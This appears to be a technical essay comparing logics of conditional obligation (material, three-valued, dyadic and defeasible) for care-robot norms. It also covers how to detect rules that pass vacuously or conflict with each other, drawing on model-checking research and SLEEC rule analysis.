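The idea that "if" narrows the range of "ought" comes from David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer. It also applies to words such as "might" and "will".

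Égré and colleagues count an argument as valid if anyone who accepts the premises must also accept the conclusion. Someone accepts a sentence if it is *not false* in any situation in the context. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and can't tell whether the user has fallen. It accepts the fallen-user rule, which is true in the situations with a fall and void in the others, but not the music rule, which is false in the situations with a fall.

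Those are the right answers, but they change when the robot looks into the living room and sees the user in the armchair. The context now contains no situation with a fall, so both rules are void in every situation. Since void counts as acceptable, the robot accepts both, along with the rule *not* to call after a fall. As with material conditionals, accepting the opposed rules f → Oc and f → O¬c is equivalent to accepting that the user has not fallen. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024) note in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* that, in their related logic of certain inference, "not C" implies "if C, then A" when C is a simple two-valued sentence.

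A designer could also require that an accepted rule be true in at least one situation in the context. The robot would then reject the music rule when it sees the user in the armchair, but it would also reject the fallen-user rule. As with material conditionals, it is better to ask which rules the robot accepts before it takes the day's observations into account.

### What follows from what

The logic allows factual detachment. If the robot accepts the fallen-user rule and learns that the user has fallen, it must accept a duty to call. But it can't infer from the absence of a duty to call that the user hasn't fallen, because when it doesn't know whether the user has fallen, it can accept both f → Oc and ¬Oc.

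Reasoning by cases also fails in this logic, and Égré and colleagues defend that result with an example from Derek Parfit. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and we don't know which. As water rises, we can block one shaft. If we block the right one, all ten survive, and if we block the wrong one, all ten die. If we block neither, one miner dies. It seems that if the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and if they are in B, we ought to block B. Yet we ought to block neither, since we don't know where they are. Reasoning by cases would give us a duty to block one shaft. That duty doesn't follow in this logic, because we can accept that the miners are in A or B without accepting either possibility.

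### "If A, then ought A"

If duties under a condition depend on the best situations where that condition holds, as in Åqvist's dyadic systems, the condition itself becomes a duty. For example, the sentence "if I drink three beers a day, I ought to do so" comes out true.

Égré and colleagues avoid this by allowing acceptable situations outside the context. They require only that at least one acceptable situation be inside it, a condition they call regularity. Even after we narrow the context to situations where I drink three beers, an acceptable situation can be one where I drink less, which makes the sentence about the beers false. Regularity also ensures that "if A, then it ought to be that not A" is never true.

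This solution has an odd consequence for the fallen-user rule. Suppose we want "if the user has fallen, the robot ought to call" to be true and "if the user has fallen, it ought to be that the user has fallen" to be false. Then the situations that count as acceptable after a fall must all include a call, and at least one must not include a fall. The designer therefore has to treat a false alarm as acceptable.

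### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's original example has four sentences: Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming; if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them; and he doesn't go. Suppose the only acceptable situation in the full context is one where Jones goes and tells them. If we narrow the context to situations where he stays at home, the acceptable ones are those where he doesn't tell them. All four sentences are then true in any situation where he stays at home. They are also independent, because the truth of any three leaves the fourth undecided.

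But nobody can *accept* all four at once. When it is settled that Jones is not going, he stays at home in every situation in the context. By regularity, at least one of these situations is acceptable, so it is no longer true that he ought to go. Égré and colleagues defend this result by arguing that going is no longer an option. Jones now has a duty not to tell his neighbours. His duty to go has lapsed, so the pragmatic oddity doesn't arise.

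This works well for the care robot that missed the eight o'clock pill. Once it accepts that it missed the delivery, it has a duty to alert the nurse, though it should again record the violation first. However, the context represents what the robot knows, not what it can still change. If at seven o'clock the robot is certain it won't deliver the pill because it has decided not to, its duty to deliver it disappears. The designer should therefore keep the robot's predictions about its own choices out of the context.

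### The objections to a dyadic operator

Égré and colleagues object that a dyadic operator O(A|C) hides the separate contributions of "if" and "ought". People who know both words understand their combination, so a theory of meaning should explain how the words combine. Cariani agrees in *Deontic Logic and Natural Language*, and adds that "may" and "must" would each need their own dyadic operator.

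They also give an example whose conclusion combines a prediction with an obligation: "If John helps his neighbours, he'll just show up, but actually he should tell them." If we treat "if" as a separate connective, this has the form H → (S ∧ OT). A dyadic obligation operator can't express the plain prediction that John will just show up, so we have to split the sentence into (H → S) ∧ O(T|H).

A designer could reply that robot rules don't have to follow English grammar. Cariani calls the study of dyadic operators "entirely unobjectionable" as logic, especially when it isn't meant to explain natural language, and points out that Kratzer's theory keeps some of that work's key ideas. Splitting the mixed sentence isn't hard either, because a single model in Parent includes both a dyadic obligation and a separate conditional for what normally holds, and so can express both halves.

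In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, the robotics researchers Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) consider the material conditional unattractive for reasoning about norms. They suggest a dyadic operator that relates an action directly to a context, and give it a value between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed) to show how strongly a community demands the action.

The objections therefore matter most for a robot that must interpret spoken instructions. For a rulebook written by engineers, the dyadic operator has an advantage, because O(m|f) stays false when the robot sees the user in the armchair.

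### Learning a norm from 1,000 observations

The third value is more clearly useful when a robot learns norms by watching people. Suppose a robot observes the lounge of a care home on 1,000 occasions. A resident is asleep on 10 of those occasions, and the staff turn off the lights on 2 of the 10. Should the robot conclude that the lights ought to be off when a resident is asleep?

| | "If a resident is asleep, the lights are off" | "If a resident is asleep, the lights are on" |
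|---|---|---|
| Resident asleep, conclusion true | 2 | 8 |
| Resident asleep, conclusion false | 8 | 2 |
| Nobody asleep | 990 | 990 |
| Materially true | 992 of 1,000 (99.2%) | 998 of 1,000 (99.8%) |
| True among relevant cases | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

A learner that adopts every rule with a success rate above 95% would adopt the first rule if it scored rules as material conditionals. It would then turn off the lights whenever a resident fell asleep, although the staff usually leave them on. It would also adopt the opposite rule. Even a rule requiring an action that nobody ever performed when a resident was asleep would score 99%, because it would be vacuously true in 990 of the 1,000 cases.

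Collecting more data can make this worse. After another 9,000 observations with nobody asleep, the first rule would be materially true in 99.92% of cases, but the rate among relevant cases would still be 20%.

Égré and colleagues define the probability of a conditional as the weight of the cases where it is true, divided by the weight of the cases where it is true or false. This excludes void cases and gives 20%. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) lists association rule mining as a norm-learning technique, and confidence, a standard measure in association rule mining, gives the same result. A learner therefore doesn't need three-valued logic to avoid the mistake, but the logic explains why this is the right rate.

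Irrelevant cases are probably very common for robots. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle report experiments in which people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a boardroom, and listed what one is supposed to do there. Of the seven actions mentioned most often for each scene, 95% were unique to that scene. Most of what a robot observes as it moves between such places will therefore be irrelevant to any given norm.

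A learner that looks for violations can also count vacuous cases in a norm's favour. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) studies how to find a conditional norm that agents obey in every good sequence of events and violate in every bad one. Agents count as obeying a norm if they don't violate it, so a norm can fit all the good sequences even if its condition never holds in them. The bad sequences provide some protection, because the condition must hold in each of them for agents to violate the norm.

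If the robot has never seen a resident asleep, the probability is zero divided by zero. Égré and colleagues stipulate that a sentence that is certain to be void has probability 1. A learner that followed this convention would be certain of every norm about sleeping residents, which brings back the original problem. Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm instead gives each norm an interval, which starts at its widest, from 0 to 1. A wider interval means the robot has less evidence, which also matters when a rate of 20% comes from only ten cases.

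Even a reliable rate measures only what people do. Many people at the beach eat ice cream and many queue for it, but Malle and colleagues point out that only queueing follows a norm. The robot would need further evidence, such as complaints when someone turns off the lights, before treating the staff's habit as a duty.

### Choosing a three-valued logic

De Finetti's motivation settles what happens when a condition is true or false, but not what happens when the condition is itself void. Égré and colleagues compare his answer with one that William Cooper proposed in 1968:

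| If the condition is void and the conclusion is … | true | void | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's conditional is | void | void | void |
| Cooper's conditional is | true | void | false |

The designer also has to decide what valid arguments preserve. Suppose they preserve truth. With de Finetti's table, "if the alarm sounds, there is a fire" is true only when the alarm sounds and there is a fire. The converse, "if there is a fire, the alarm sounds", is true in exactly the same case, so each implies the other. The converse no longer follows if an argument is instead valid when it never leads from non-false premises to a false conclusion. But then we can't always infer A from C and "if C, then A", because when C is void and A is false, neither premise is false but the conclusion is.

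Égré and colleagues show that each of the five standard definitions of validity has at least one serious defect when combined with de Finetti's table. Cooper's table, which the DEON proposal uses, avoids these defects if validity is defined as preserving non-falsity. However, in a 2013 experiment by Baratgin and colleagues, people's judgements fitted de Finetti's table better.

Giving a norm no truth value when its condition fails also requires a new truth table for "and". Under the usual three-valued table, "if the user has fallen, call for help; and if the user has not fallen, lock the door" can never be true, because one half always lacks a truth value. Cooper therefore counts a true sentence joined by "and" to one without a truth value as true. But if we replace the first half with the rejected music rule, the whole is still true when the user has not fallen and the robot ought to lock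 the door.

### Conditionals inside conditionals

The three-valued conditional allows import-export, so a designer can still flatten nested exceptions like those in the curtain rule. This is an advantage over other alternatives to the material conditional.

Uncertainty makes such nesting risky, as Vann McGee's example from the 1980 US presidential election shows. Reagan, a Republican, led the polls, Carter, a Democrat, was second, and Anderson, another Republican, was further behind. It was certain that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. A Republican was also likely to win. But it was unlikely that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter had a better chance. A robot that draws conclusions from merely probable premises could likewise accept an unlikely conclusion.

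Cooper's table behaves like the material conditional when one conditional is the *condition* of another. In the earlier example, "if it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile", the inner conditional is void if nobody dropped the glass. Cooper treats a void condition like a true one, so the whole sentence is false unless the glass was fragile. The safeguard that reports a fault if the robot has a music rule would also go off again when nobody has fallen. De Finetti's table would make both sentences void. The DEON paper leaves conditionals of this kind aside.

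### What to do with a void norm

A void norm gives the robot no duty, but the robot still needs to know what it may do. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) treats a norm as relevant only when its condition holds, and permits everything that no relevant norm forbids. That default is reasonable if the list of norms is complete. A robot that is still learning should be more careful, since it may not yet have learned a prohibition that applies.

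The robot also shouldn't confuse "void" with "unknown". If it can't tell whether the user has fallen, the fallen-user rule may already be in force, and the robot should check. If it knows that the user is in the armchair, the rule is void and there is nothing to check.

The robot also should not delete a rule because it is void. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) stores each norm as a separate record containing a context, a behaviour and a status (obligatory, optional or impermissible). The record remains when the context is false, so the robot can tell the fallen-user rule from the music rule even when both are void, as it can with other explicit lists of rules.

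## When a duty can be drawn from a norm, and what happens to exceptions

To act on a conditional norm, a robot has to conclude that it ought to do something now. For this it needs factual detachment, the inference from "A is obligatory given C" and C to "A is obligatory". Some logics block this step. Their defenders face a question raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: what is the point of a conditional norm if nobody can ever detach the duty from its condition? But a robot that detaches duties freely can end up with opposite duties, and the proposals differ most in how they deal with this.

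### Two conflicts

Two norms from the curtain example are enough to produce the first conflict. Let r be "the user asks the robot to open the curtains", u be "the user is undressed" and p be "the robot opens the curtains".

1. O(p|r): the robot ought to open the curtains if asked.
2. O(¬p|r ∧ u): it ought not to open them if asked while the user is undressed.
3. An undressed user asks, so r and u are both true.
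4. From line 1 and r, the robot ought to open the curtains.
5. From line 2 and r ∧ u, it ought not to open them.

This derivation never strengthens a condition. Strengthening would turn line 1 into O(p|r ∧ u), which would contradict line 2 even if nobody had asked for anything. Loewer and Belzer discuss a logic by Azizah al-Hibri that rejects strengthening, allows factual detachment and rules out contradictory duties. In that logic, lines 1 and 2 can't both be true when an undressed user asks. Loewer and Belzer conclude that al-Hibri's conditional norms express *actual* duties, which nothing can override. Line 1 is more naturally a *prima facie* duty, which other facts can override.

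Line 1 becomes false on the counterfactual reading when an undressed user asks, and on the three-valued reading once the robot learns that an undressed user has asked. The robot then gets the right duty, but the general rule seems to be lost.

The second conflict also uses *deontic detachment*, which infers that A is obligatory from "A is obligatory given C" and "C is obligatory". (Patricia Greenspan named the two kinds of detachment in 1975.) Robots need it for planning. If a robot ought to bring a pill at eight, and ought to bring water if it brings the pill, it should fill the glass before it sets out. In the promise example, where k is "you keep the promise" and a is "you apologise", the two kinds of detachment collide:

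1. O(k), O(¬a|k), O(a|¬k) and ¬k are all true.
2. From O(k) and O(¬a|k), deontic detachment gives O(¬a).
3. From ¬k and O(a|¬k), factual detachment gives O(a).

Most logicians have kept one kind of detachment and dropped the other. David Lewis's logic of ranked worlds allows deontic detachment, while Mott's and al-Hibri's logics allow factual detachment. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* (1995) argues that neither side can justify dropping the other's rule. That seems right for robots, which have to plan as well as act.

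The two conflicts also need to be recorded differently. A robot that leaves the curtains closed for an undressed user has done nothing wrong, because the exception cancels the general duty, whereas someone who breaks a promise has violated a duty that applied. Willer (2014), in *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts*, warns against treating a violated norm as one that never applied.

### Writing the exception into the condition

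Replacing line 1 with O(p|r ∧ ¬u), "open the curtains if asked by a dressed user", removes the curtain conflict. The two conditions can then never both be true, so factual detachment is safe. Troquard and colleagues get this result when they compile a rule, because each part of the compiled formula excludes the next exception. Designers who use strict or relevant conditionals have to write exceptions into their rules in much the same way, since both conditionals allow strengthening.

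Exceptions that arise after a rule is triggered are harder to write into it. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives a rule that a robot must examine a patient within five minutes of meeting them, unless the patient is stressed, in which case it must not examine them within two minutes. The exception depends on whether the patient is stressed when the meeting triggers the rule, so it doesn't cover a patient who becomes stressed a minute later.

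The conflict between the fallen-user rule and the smoke-alarm rule is of this kind, because the alarm sounds after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban on calling emergency support to one minute. The alarm rule allows two minutes for the call, so the robot always has at least a minute left to make it. But the shorter ban applies to every fall, with or without a fire, so after one minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the wishes of an alert user who has refused help. This weakens the user's protection considerably in order to resolve a rare combination of events.

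The promise example has no exception that could be written into a norm to remove its contradiction. If "ought" has narrow scope, material, strict, counterfactual and relevant conditionals avoid the contradiction because they do not allow deontic detachment. The duty not to apologise then arises only if you actually keep the promise. Likewise, the robot has no duty to bring water until it is already true that it brings the pill. If the list of norms is short, the designer can add one to fill the glass at five to eight.

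### Waiting until the facts are settled

Logics that rank worlds usually allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. Loewer and Belzer combine this idea with explicit times. In their version of Chisholm's example, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. She ought to call ahead if she buys it and ought not to call if she doesn't, and she doesn't buy it. While she can still buy the ticket, she ought to buy it and call. Once it is too late to buy it, she ought not to call. The opposite duties hold at different times, so the logic keeps both kinds of detachment without contradiction.

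Resolving the curtain conflict requires a further restriction. It may be settled that the user has asked, but it is also settled that the user is undressed, which changes the duty. The safest policy would be to detach duties only from a complete description of everything settled, but no robot has one. Loewer and Belzer therefore require only that the condition be *ethically sufficient*. C is ethically sufficient for A if, whenever C is settled and A is still possible, no other fact affects whether A is obligatory or forbidden. "The user has asked" isn't ethically sufficient for opening the curtains, because it also matters whether the user is dressed.

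But whether a condition is sufficient is itself a value judgement, as Loewer and Belzer point out against John Searle's attempt to derive a duty from the bare fact that someone made a promise. If a designer certifies that "the user has asked and is dressed" is sufficient, they are claiming that there are no further exceptions, which the eye-surgery case would disprove. So this approach requires as much foresight as writing exceptions into the condition. Its advantage is that the designer can leave the general norm unchanged and state the doubtful assumption separately, where it is easier to revise.

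The designer also has to decide what counts as settled. Carmo and Jones distinguish what is fixed given the agents' decisions from what is fixed whatever they decide. In their logic, once you have decided to break your promise, you *actually* ought to apologise, although *ideally* you ought to keep the promise and not apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it too easy to get rid of a duty, since you could still change your mind.

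Moral philosophers have a similar dispute. *Deontic Logic and Ethics* (Nair 2021) discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of someone invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. It would be best to accept and behave well, worse to decline, and worst to accept and misbehave. The guest could behave well but would not. *Possibilists* say that the guest ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best available course. *Actualists* deny this, because accepting would lead to the worst outcome.

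A robot that derives duties from predictions of its own bad behaviour follows the actualist view. This is reasonable if the prediction concerns a known fault that its planning software can't correct, but not if the software could choose differently.

Some violations are never settled. In the earlier example, a cottage ought to have no dog, but ought to have a warning sign if it has one. The owner could give the dog away at any time, but visitors need the sign today. Willer notes that attention to time doesn't easily solve such cases. *Conditional Obligation* also rejects Greenspan's time-based treatment, and makes detachment depend on both the truth and the normative status of a norm's parts.

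### Conflicts that don't depend on the facts

Restricting factual detachment is not always enough. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, derive a conflict from Chisholm's norms without using the fact that anyone has violated one. Applied to the promise, the derivation runs as follows:

1. From O(k) and O(¬a|k), a form of deontic detachment gives O(k ∧ ¬a): you ought to keep the promise and not apologise.
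2. Dropping the first half gives O(¬a).
3. Strengthening the condition gives O(¬a|¬k): if you break the promise, you ought not to apologise.

The derived duty O(¬a|¬k) contradicts O(a|¬k). Allowing strengthening only when the duty is still possible under the new condition doesn't prevent this, because you can break a promise and not apologise. Van der Torre and Tan instead restrict the order of the steps, so that one may strengthen conditions only before dropping parts of a duty. O(k ∧ ¬a) can't be strengthened with ¬k, since nobody can both keep and break the promise, and once we reach O(¬a), strengthening is no longer allowed. The drawback is that the software has to track how it derived each duty, which Van der Torre and Tan handle with two "ought" operators, one for each phase.

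Restricted strengthening also causes trouble when combined with reasoning by cases. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, finds an example in Carmo and Jones's latest system. Given that a student gets an A or a B, the grade ought to be an A, and given a C or a D, it ought to be a C. In both cases the grade ought to be "A or C", so this is also the duty given any grade from A to D. If an A is impossible, "A or C" is still possible and therefore still obligatory, so given a B, C or D, the student ought to get a C, even though a B is better.

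Kjos-Hanssen checked the results in the proof assistant Lean. One theorem shows that the strongest version of Carmo and Jones's 1997 system allows at most one forbidden world. That is too few to model a robot, which can usually do wrong in many ways.

### Ranking rules and weighing violations

Defeasible rules leave the general curtain norm as it is and rank the exception above it, so new information can remove a duty as well as add one. Calinescu and colleagues suggest such a ranking for the robot's runtime controls, where a smoke alarm takes priority over the user's refusal of help. With this ranking, the ban on calling wouldn't have to be shortened for ordinary falls.

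Willer keeps both kinds of detachment by allowing conclusions to be withdrawn in the same way. If you know only that Mary is in Chicago or New York, you accept that she might be in Chicago. When you learn that she isn't in Chicago, you stop accepting this. Similarly, from Jones's duty to help his neighbours and his duty to tell them he is coming if he goes, we may conclude that he ought to tell them he is coming. When we add that he isn't going, we withdraw this conclusion and infer that he ought *not* to tell them so.

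Daniel Bonevac's defeasible conditional has a similar result, because factual detachment takes precedence over deontic detachment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may confuse violation with defeat. On Bonevac's account, once you have broken the promise, we can no longer derive a duty not to apologise, so we can't say that you violate that duty when you apologise. This does no harm when a robot is deciding what to do next, but it might cause problems in the robot's log, so designers should record past violations separately from current duties.

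In *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) attach to each norm a list of what must follow from the facts and a list of what must not. For example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is night. Adding another exception means adding an entry to the second list. Their agent is *credulous*, meaning it accepts any duty in at least one acceptable set of conclusions. Opposite duties can belong to different sets, so a robot would still need a way to choose between them.

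Engesser and Ciabattoni keep both curtain duties in force and choose the action whose violations have the lower total weight. The promise conflict doesn't arise because their logic lacks deontic detachment. However, following the exception still counts as violating the general rule.

### The proposals side by side

In the table, "every norm" means every norm with the condition in question, including those the designers rejected. For material, strict, counterfactual and relevant conditionals, "ought" has narrow scope.

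| Proposal | Condition false but possible | Condition impossible | Exception | After you break the promise | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | every norm is true | every norm is true | write it into the condition | duty to apologise; old duty remains | solvers for propositional logic, conflict checkers |
| Strict conditional | no effect | every norm is true | write it in; a forgotten one makes the norm false | duty to apologise; old duty remains | model checkers |
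| Counterfactual | depends on the closest situations | every norm is true | general norm is false while the exception applies | duty to apologise; old duty remains | research prover, seconds per query |
| Dyadic, best worlds | no effect | every norm is true, unless the definition excludes this | can be true, but then ought not to arise | duty to apologise once the violation is settled | Isabelle/HOL |
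| Ranked defeasible rules | no effect | no effect | stronger rule wins | duty to apologise; log the violation separately | SPINdle, answer set solvers |
| Atoms with weights | no effect | no effect | both duties hold; lower cost wins | duty to apologise; old duty remains | propositional solvers; weighing not yet implemented |
| Relevant conditional (R) | no effect | no effect | write it in, or add a ranking | duty to apologise; old duty remains | few; MaGIC finds counterexamples |
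| Three-valued conditional | robot accepts every norm once it knows the condition is false | robot accepts every norm | general norm is false once the exception is known | duty to apologise; old duty lapses | rule-mining scores, for learning |

The proposals that handle false and impossible conditions best aren't always the easiest to use. Relevance logic handles both well but has little software, and the material conditional has the most software even though it handles both worst.

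### Short lists and open settings

For a short, fixed list of rules, the material conditional with written-in exceptions is probably the best choice if the robot never derives new norms from the day's facts. The designers can check the whole list before the robot starts work. A list of 40 rules, for example, has only 780 pairs, which a computer can easily search for conflicts.

Rules can conflict as a set even when every pair is compatible. If three rules each require a two-minute task within the next five minutes, for example, the robot can complete any two of the tasks in time but not all three. Calinescu and colleagues therefore recommend two complementary tools, one that compares pairs of rules in detail and another, *LEGOS-SLEEC*, that examines the whole set. *LEGOS-SLEEC* can also find sets that fail to prevent a harm the designers have listed, or that forbid something the robot must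 be able to do.

Explicit defeasible rules seem better in an open setting, such as a home where the robot meets new people and its users change its rules. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Loewer and Belzer give a legal example of an unforeseen case, Riggs, in which a grandson had murdered the grandfather whose will made him an heir. The will was valid, but the court ruled that he ought not to inherit, because nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. The court could add this exception without rewriting the law of wills, and a designer who uses defeasible rules can add exceptions to a robot's rules in the same way.

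However, a ranking helps only with conflicts that somebody has ranked, so designers of systems for open settings should also specify a default for other conflicts, such as asking a person or choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A robot that plans ahead should use deontic detachment, but withdraw a derived duty once it can no longer fulfil the duty it was derived from.

Existing tests don't show which approach works better in practice. The exercise robot's tests checked only whether the software follows the interpretation of the rules built into it. *LEGOS-SLEEC* reports a preliminary study in which eight stakeholders assessed the tool but not rival logics. A better experiment would give the same rules to two teams, one that writes exceptions into conditions and one that ranks rules. Both teams would then add exceptions one at a time. People who hadn't written the rules would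 judge what the robot ought to do in each scenario, including scenarios where it has already violated a duty.

If the first team kept forgetting to update old rules, that would favour ranking. If the second team's robot often had no duty because nobody had ranked two rules, that would favour written-in exceptions. Logs from working robots would also help by showing how often they meet exceptions nobody foresaw.

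Researchers can run part of this comparison without teams or robots. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) translates several logics, including Carmo and Jones's, into higher-order logic while preserving the differences in which inferences each allows. Researchers could use such translations to apply each logic to the same rules and scenarios, and count how often the resulting duties match the human judgements.

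## Rules that are satisfied because they are never triggered

A scenario tests a conditional rule only if the rule's condition arises in it. Suppose a team runs a care robot through a hundred simulated afternoons, and the user never falls. The robot satisfies its rule about fallen users in all hundred runs, but a robot that was switched off would too. The results therefore don't show whether the robot would follow the rule if the user fell.

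When nobody falls, the robot complies vacuously with the fallen-user rule under every proposal, including those that replace the material conditional. Depending on the logic, the rule itself may be vacuously true, void or an unused entry on a list. Vacuous compliance is a problem when people take it as evidence that the robot would do its duty if someone did fall.

Days without a fall also inflate the robot's compliance rate, just as irrelevant observations inflated the scores of the rules about sleeping residents. A simple improvement, based on de Finetti's three values, would be to log each rule as obeyed, violated or not triggered.

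### "Every request is answered"

Engineers who verify hardware have dealt with this problem for decades. They use model checkers to prove that a design meets a specification in every possible run. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the standard example, "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never generates a request satisfies this specification, even if it couldn't acknowledge one. Beatty and Bryant called the problem "antecedent failure" in 1994, the antecedent being the "if" part of a conditional.

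Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design. They added that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure is one laboratory's estimate for hardware, so it doesn't measure how many robot norms pass vacuously.

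When we say that a robot "always" follows a rule, we may also mean either every possible run or only the runs logged so far. A model checker reports a vacuous pass when *no possible run* contains a request. If no possible run of a care robot's model contains a fall, the model represents the user badly. A log with no falls last week shows only that the user didn't fall, which doesn't indicate a modelling error.

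In 2001, Beer and colleagues defined a vacuous pass as one where some part of the specification could be replaced with any other formula and the system would still pass. For example, a robot might be checked against the specification "always, if the user has fallen, the robot eventually calls for help". If the user never falls in the model, we can replace "calls for help" with "plays music", and the robot still passes. The same substitution produced the unwanted norms in the narrow-scope formula.

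Nobody can try every replacement, but Kupferman and Vardi showed in 2003 that it is enough to try "true" and "false". If the part occurs only once, one of these two is the hardest replacement to satisfy, so if the system passes with that one, it passes with anything. For the fallen-user rule, this gives two tests:

- **Replace "calls for help" with "false".** A conditional with a false conclusion is true only if its condition is false, so the specification becomes "the user never falls". If this passes, the original pass was vacuous.
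- **Replace "the user has fallen" with "true".** The specification becomes "whatever happens, the robot calls for help again and again". If this passes, the condition makes no difference.

The second test catches a robot that calls the emergency services every ten minutes. This robot never violates the fallen-user rule, but it isn't responding to falls. A material conditional is true whenever its condition is false or its conclusion is true, and each test looks for one of these cases. Engineers can therefore keep the material conditional in their specifications and check separately whether the condition and the conclusion both matter, which is close to what relevance logicians wanted from the conditional itself.

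The tests are harder when the same expression occurs several times in a rule. In the compiled curtain rule, whether the user is dressed appears in all three parts, sometimes negated. To find out whether clothing matters, we have to replace every occurrence at once, and neither "true" nor "false" then makes the rule hardest to satisfy. According to *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the standard results, deciding whether such an expression matters is co-NP-complete for one common temporal logic.

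In 2003, Armoni and colleagues found a further difficulty with the 2001 definition. The specification "if p is true now, it will be true in the next state" can change from vacuous to non-vacuous when an engineer adds an unrelated letter to the model, because there are then more formulas to substitute for p. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition that such additions don't affect. It gives the same results as the older one for parts that occur only once, so a designer who checks one trigger and one response at a time can keep using the simple tests.

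### Vacuous test runs

No algorithm can verify every model of a machine that moves in continuous time and space, such as a robot or a car, so engineers also rely on test runs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) extended vacuity detection to recordings of these runs. For each conditional in the specification, a program checks whether the condition was false throughout the period when it could have mattered. If so, it reports the run as vacuous, so that engineers can find out why the tests never triggered the rule.

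The program may have to check a longer period than the one named in the rule. Suppose a rule requires that whenever the user falls during the first hour of the robot's shift, the robot must reply within one minute each time the user speaks in the next ten minutes. A fall can occur as late as minute 60, so speech can matter until minute 70. The program would therefore check whether the user was silent for all 70 minutes.

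This check can miss a vacuous pass. If the user speaks at minute 5, falls at minute 30 and then says nothing, the rule about answering never applies, but the program doesn't report this because the user did speak during the 70 minutes. For rules with one condition inside another, a designer should check that the inner condition arose after the outer one.

Dokhanchi and colleagues also look for specifications that are faulty regardless of what the machine does. They examined 87 specifications from a study in which 20 people from a university and 10 from industry used a graphical tool to formalise requirements for a car. Five of the 87 were either impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate, nine contained a redundant requirement, and five more contained some other part that made no difference. In total, 22% of the specifications were faulty, although the participants only had to translate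 short English sentences.

One of these mistakes comes from the material conditional. The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the car goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent to a separate survey, who had a background in formal logic, wrote instead that at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for 20 seconds. A parked car satisfies this version, because the conditional is vacuously true at any moment when the speed is 100 or less. A car that stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds also satisfies it, so every car does.

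A rule that must hold "always" can use "if", but a rule that must hold "at some time" usually needs "and". If a designer writes "at some time this evening, if the user is awake, the robot offers water", the robot can satisfy the rule without offering water by waiting for the user to fall asleep.

Checking for vacuity matters more when software writes the specifications. Ankireddy and colleagues report that language models often produce vacuous specifications for chips, and that none of the eleven earlier systems they compared checked for this. Their own system applies the standard vacuity rules to each specification and discards any that fail. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Newer models may make the mistake less often, but the check is just as useful for a designer who asks one to draft a robot's rules.

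### Rules that nobody can trigger without a violation

Rules can also make each other vacuous. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in SLEEC rules. It counts a conditional obligation as fulfilled if the condition is false when the obligation would arise, or if the robot does what the obligation requires. A robot obeys a whole rule in a given run if it makes the required response every time the trigger occurs.

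In this version of the curtain example, rule r5 requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request from a user who is not underdressed. In one run, an underdressed user asks and nothing else happens. The run fulfils r5 because the condition about clothing is false. Now suppose somebody adds rule r8, which forbids the robot from opening the curtains within 40 minutes of the user's request.

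| What happens | r5 | r8 | Can the robot obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dressed user asks | open within 30 minutes | do not open for 40 minutes | no |
| An underdressed user asks | not triggered | do not open for 40 minutes | yes |
| Nobody asks | not triggered | not triggered | yes |

The two rules are consistent in classical logic, because a robot obeys both in any run where no dressed user asks, so an ordinary consistency check doesn't reveal a problem. Feng and colleagues call r5 *vacuously conflicting*, meaning that no run that obeys all the rules triggers it. r8 isn't vacuously conflicting, because an underdressed user can trigger it without causing a violation.

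A rule requires a response only if its trigger occurs. To detect the conflict, their program therefore adds a statement, which they call a *fact*, that requires the trigger to occur. For r5, the fact is that at some time a user who is not underdressed asks for open curtains. The program then searches for a run that contains this request and obeys both rules. No such run exists, so r5 is vacuously conflicting.

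Vacuous conflicts can also involve longer chains. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives an abstract example that we can adapt to the care robot:

1. If the user falls, call the neighbour within five minutes.
2. If the robot calls the neighbour, unlock the front door within five minutes.
3. If the user falls, do not unlock the front door for ten minutes.

After a fall, the first two rules require the robot to unlock the door within ten minutes, and the third forbids it. The robot can obey all three rules only if the user never falls.

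Designers should repair these vacuous conflicts first, because they make other checks unreliable. For example, the program marks a rule as redundant if the other rules imply it. With r5 and r8 in place, it would mark "when a dressed user asks, play music" as redundant, because no run that obeys r5 and r8 contains such a request. The rejected norm would then seem to follow from the adopted ones.

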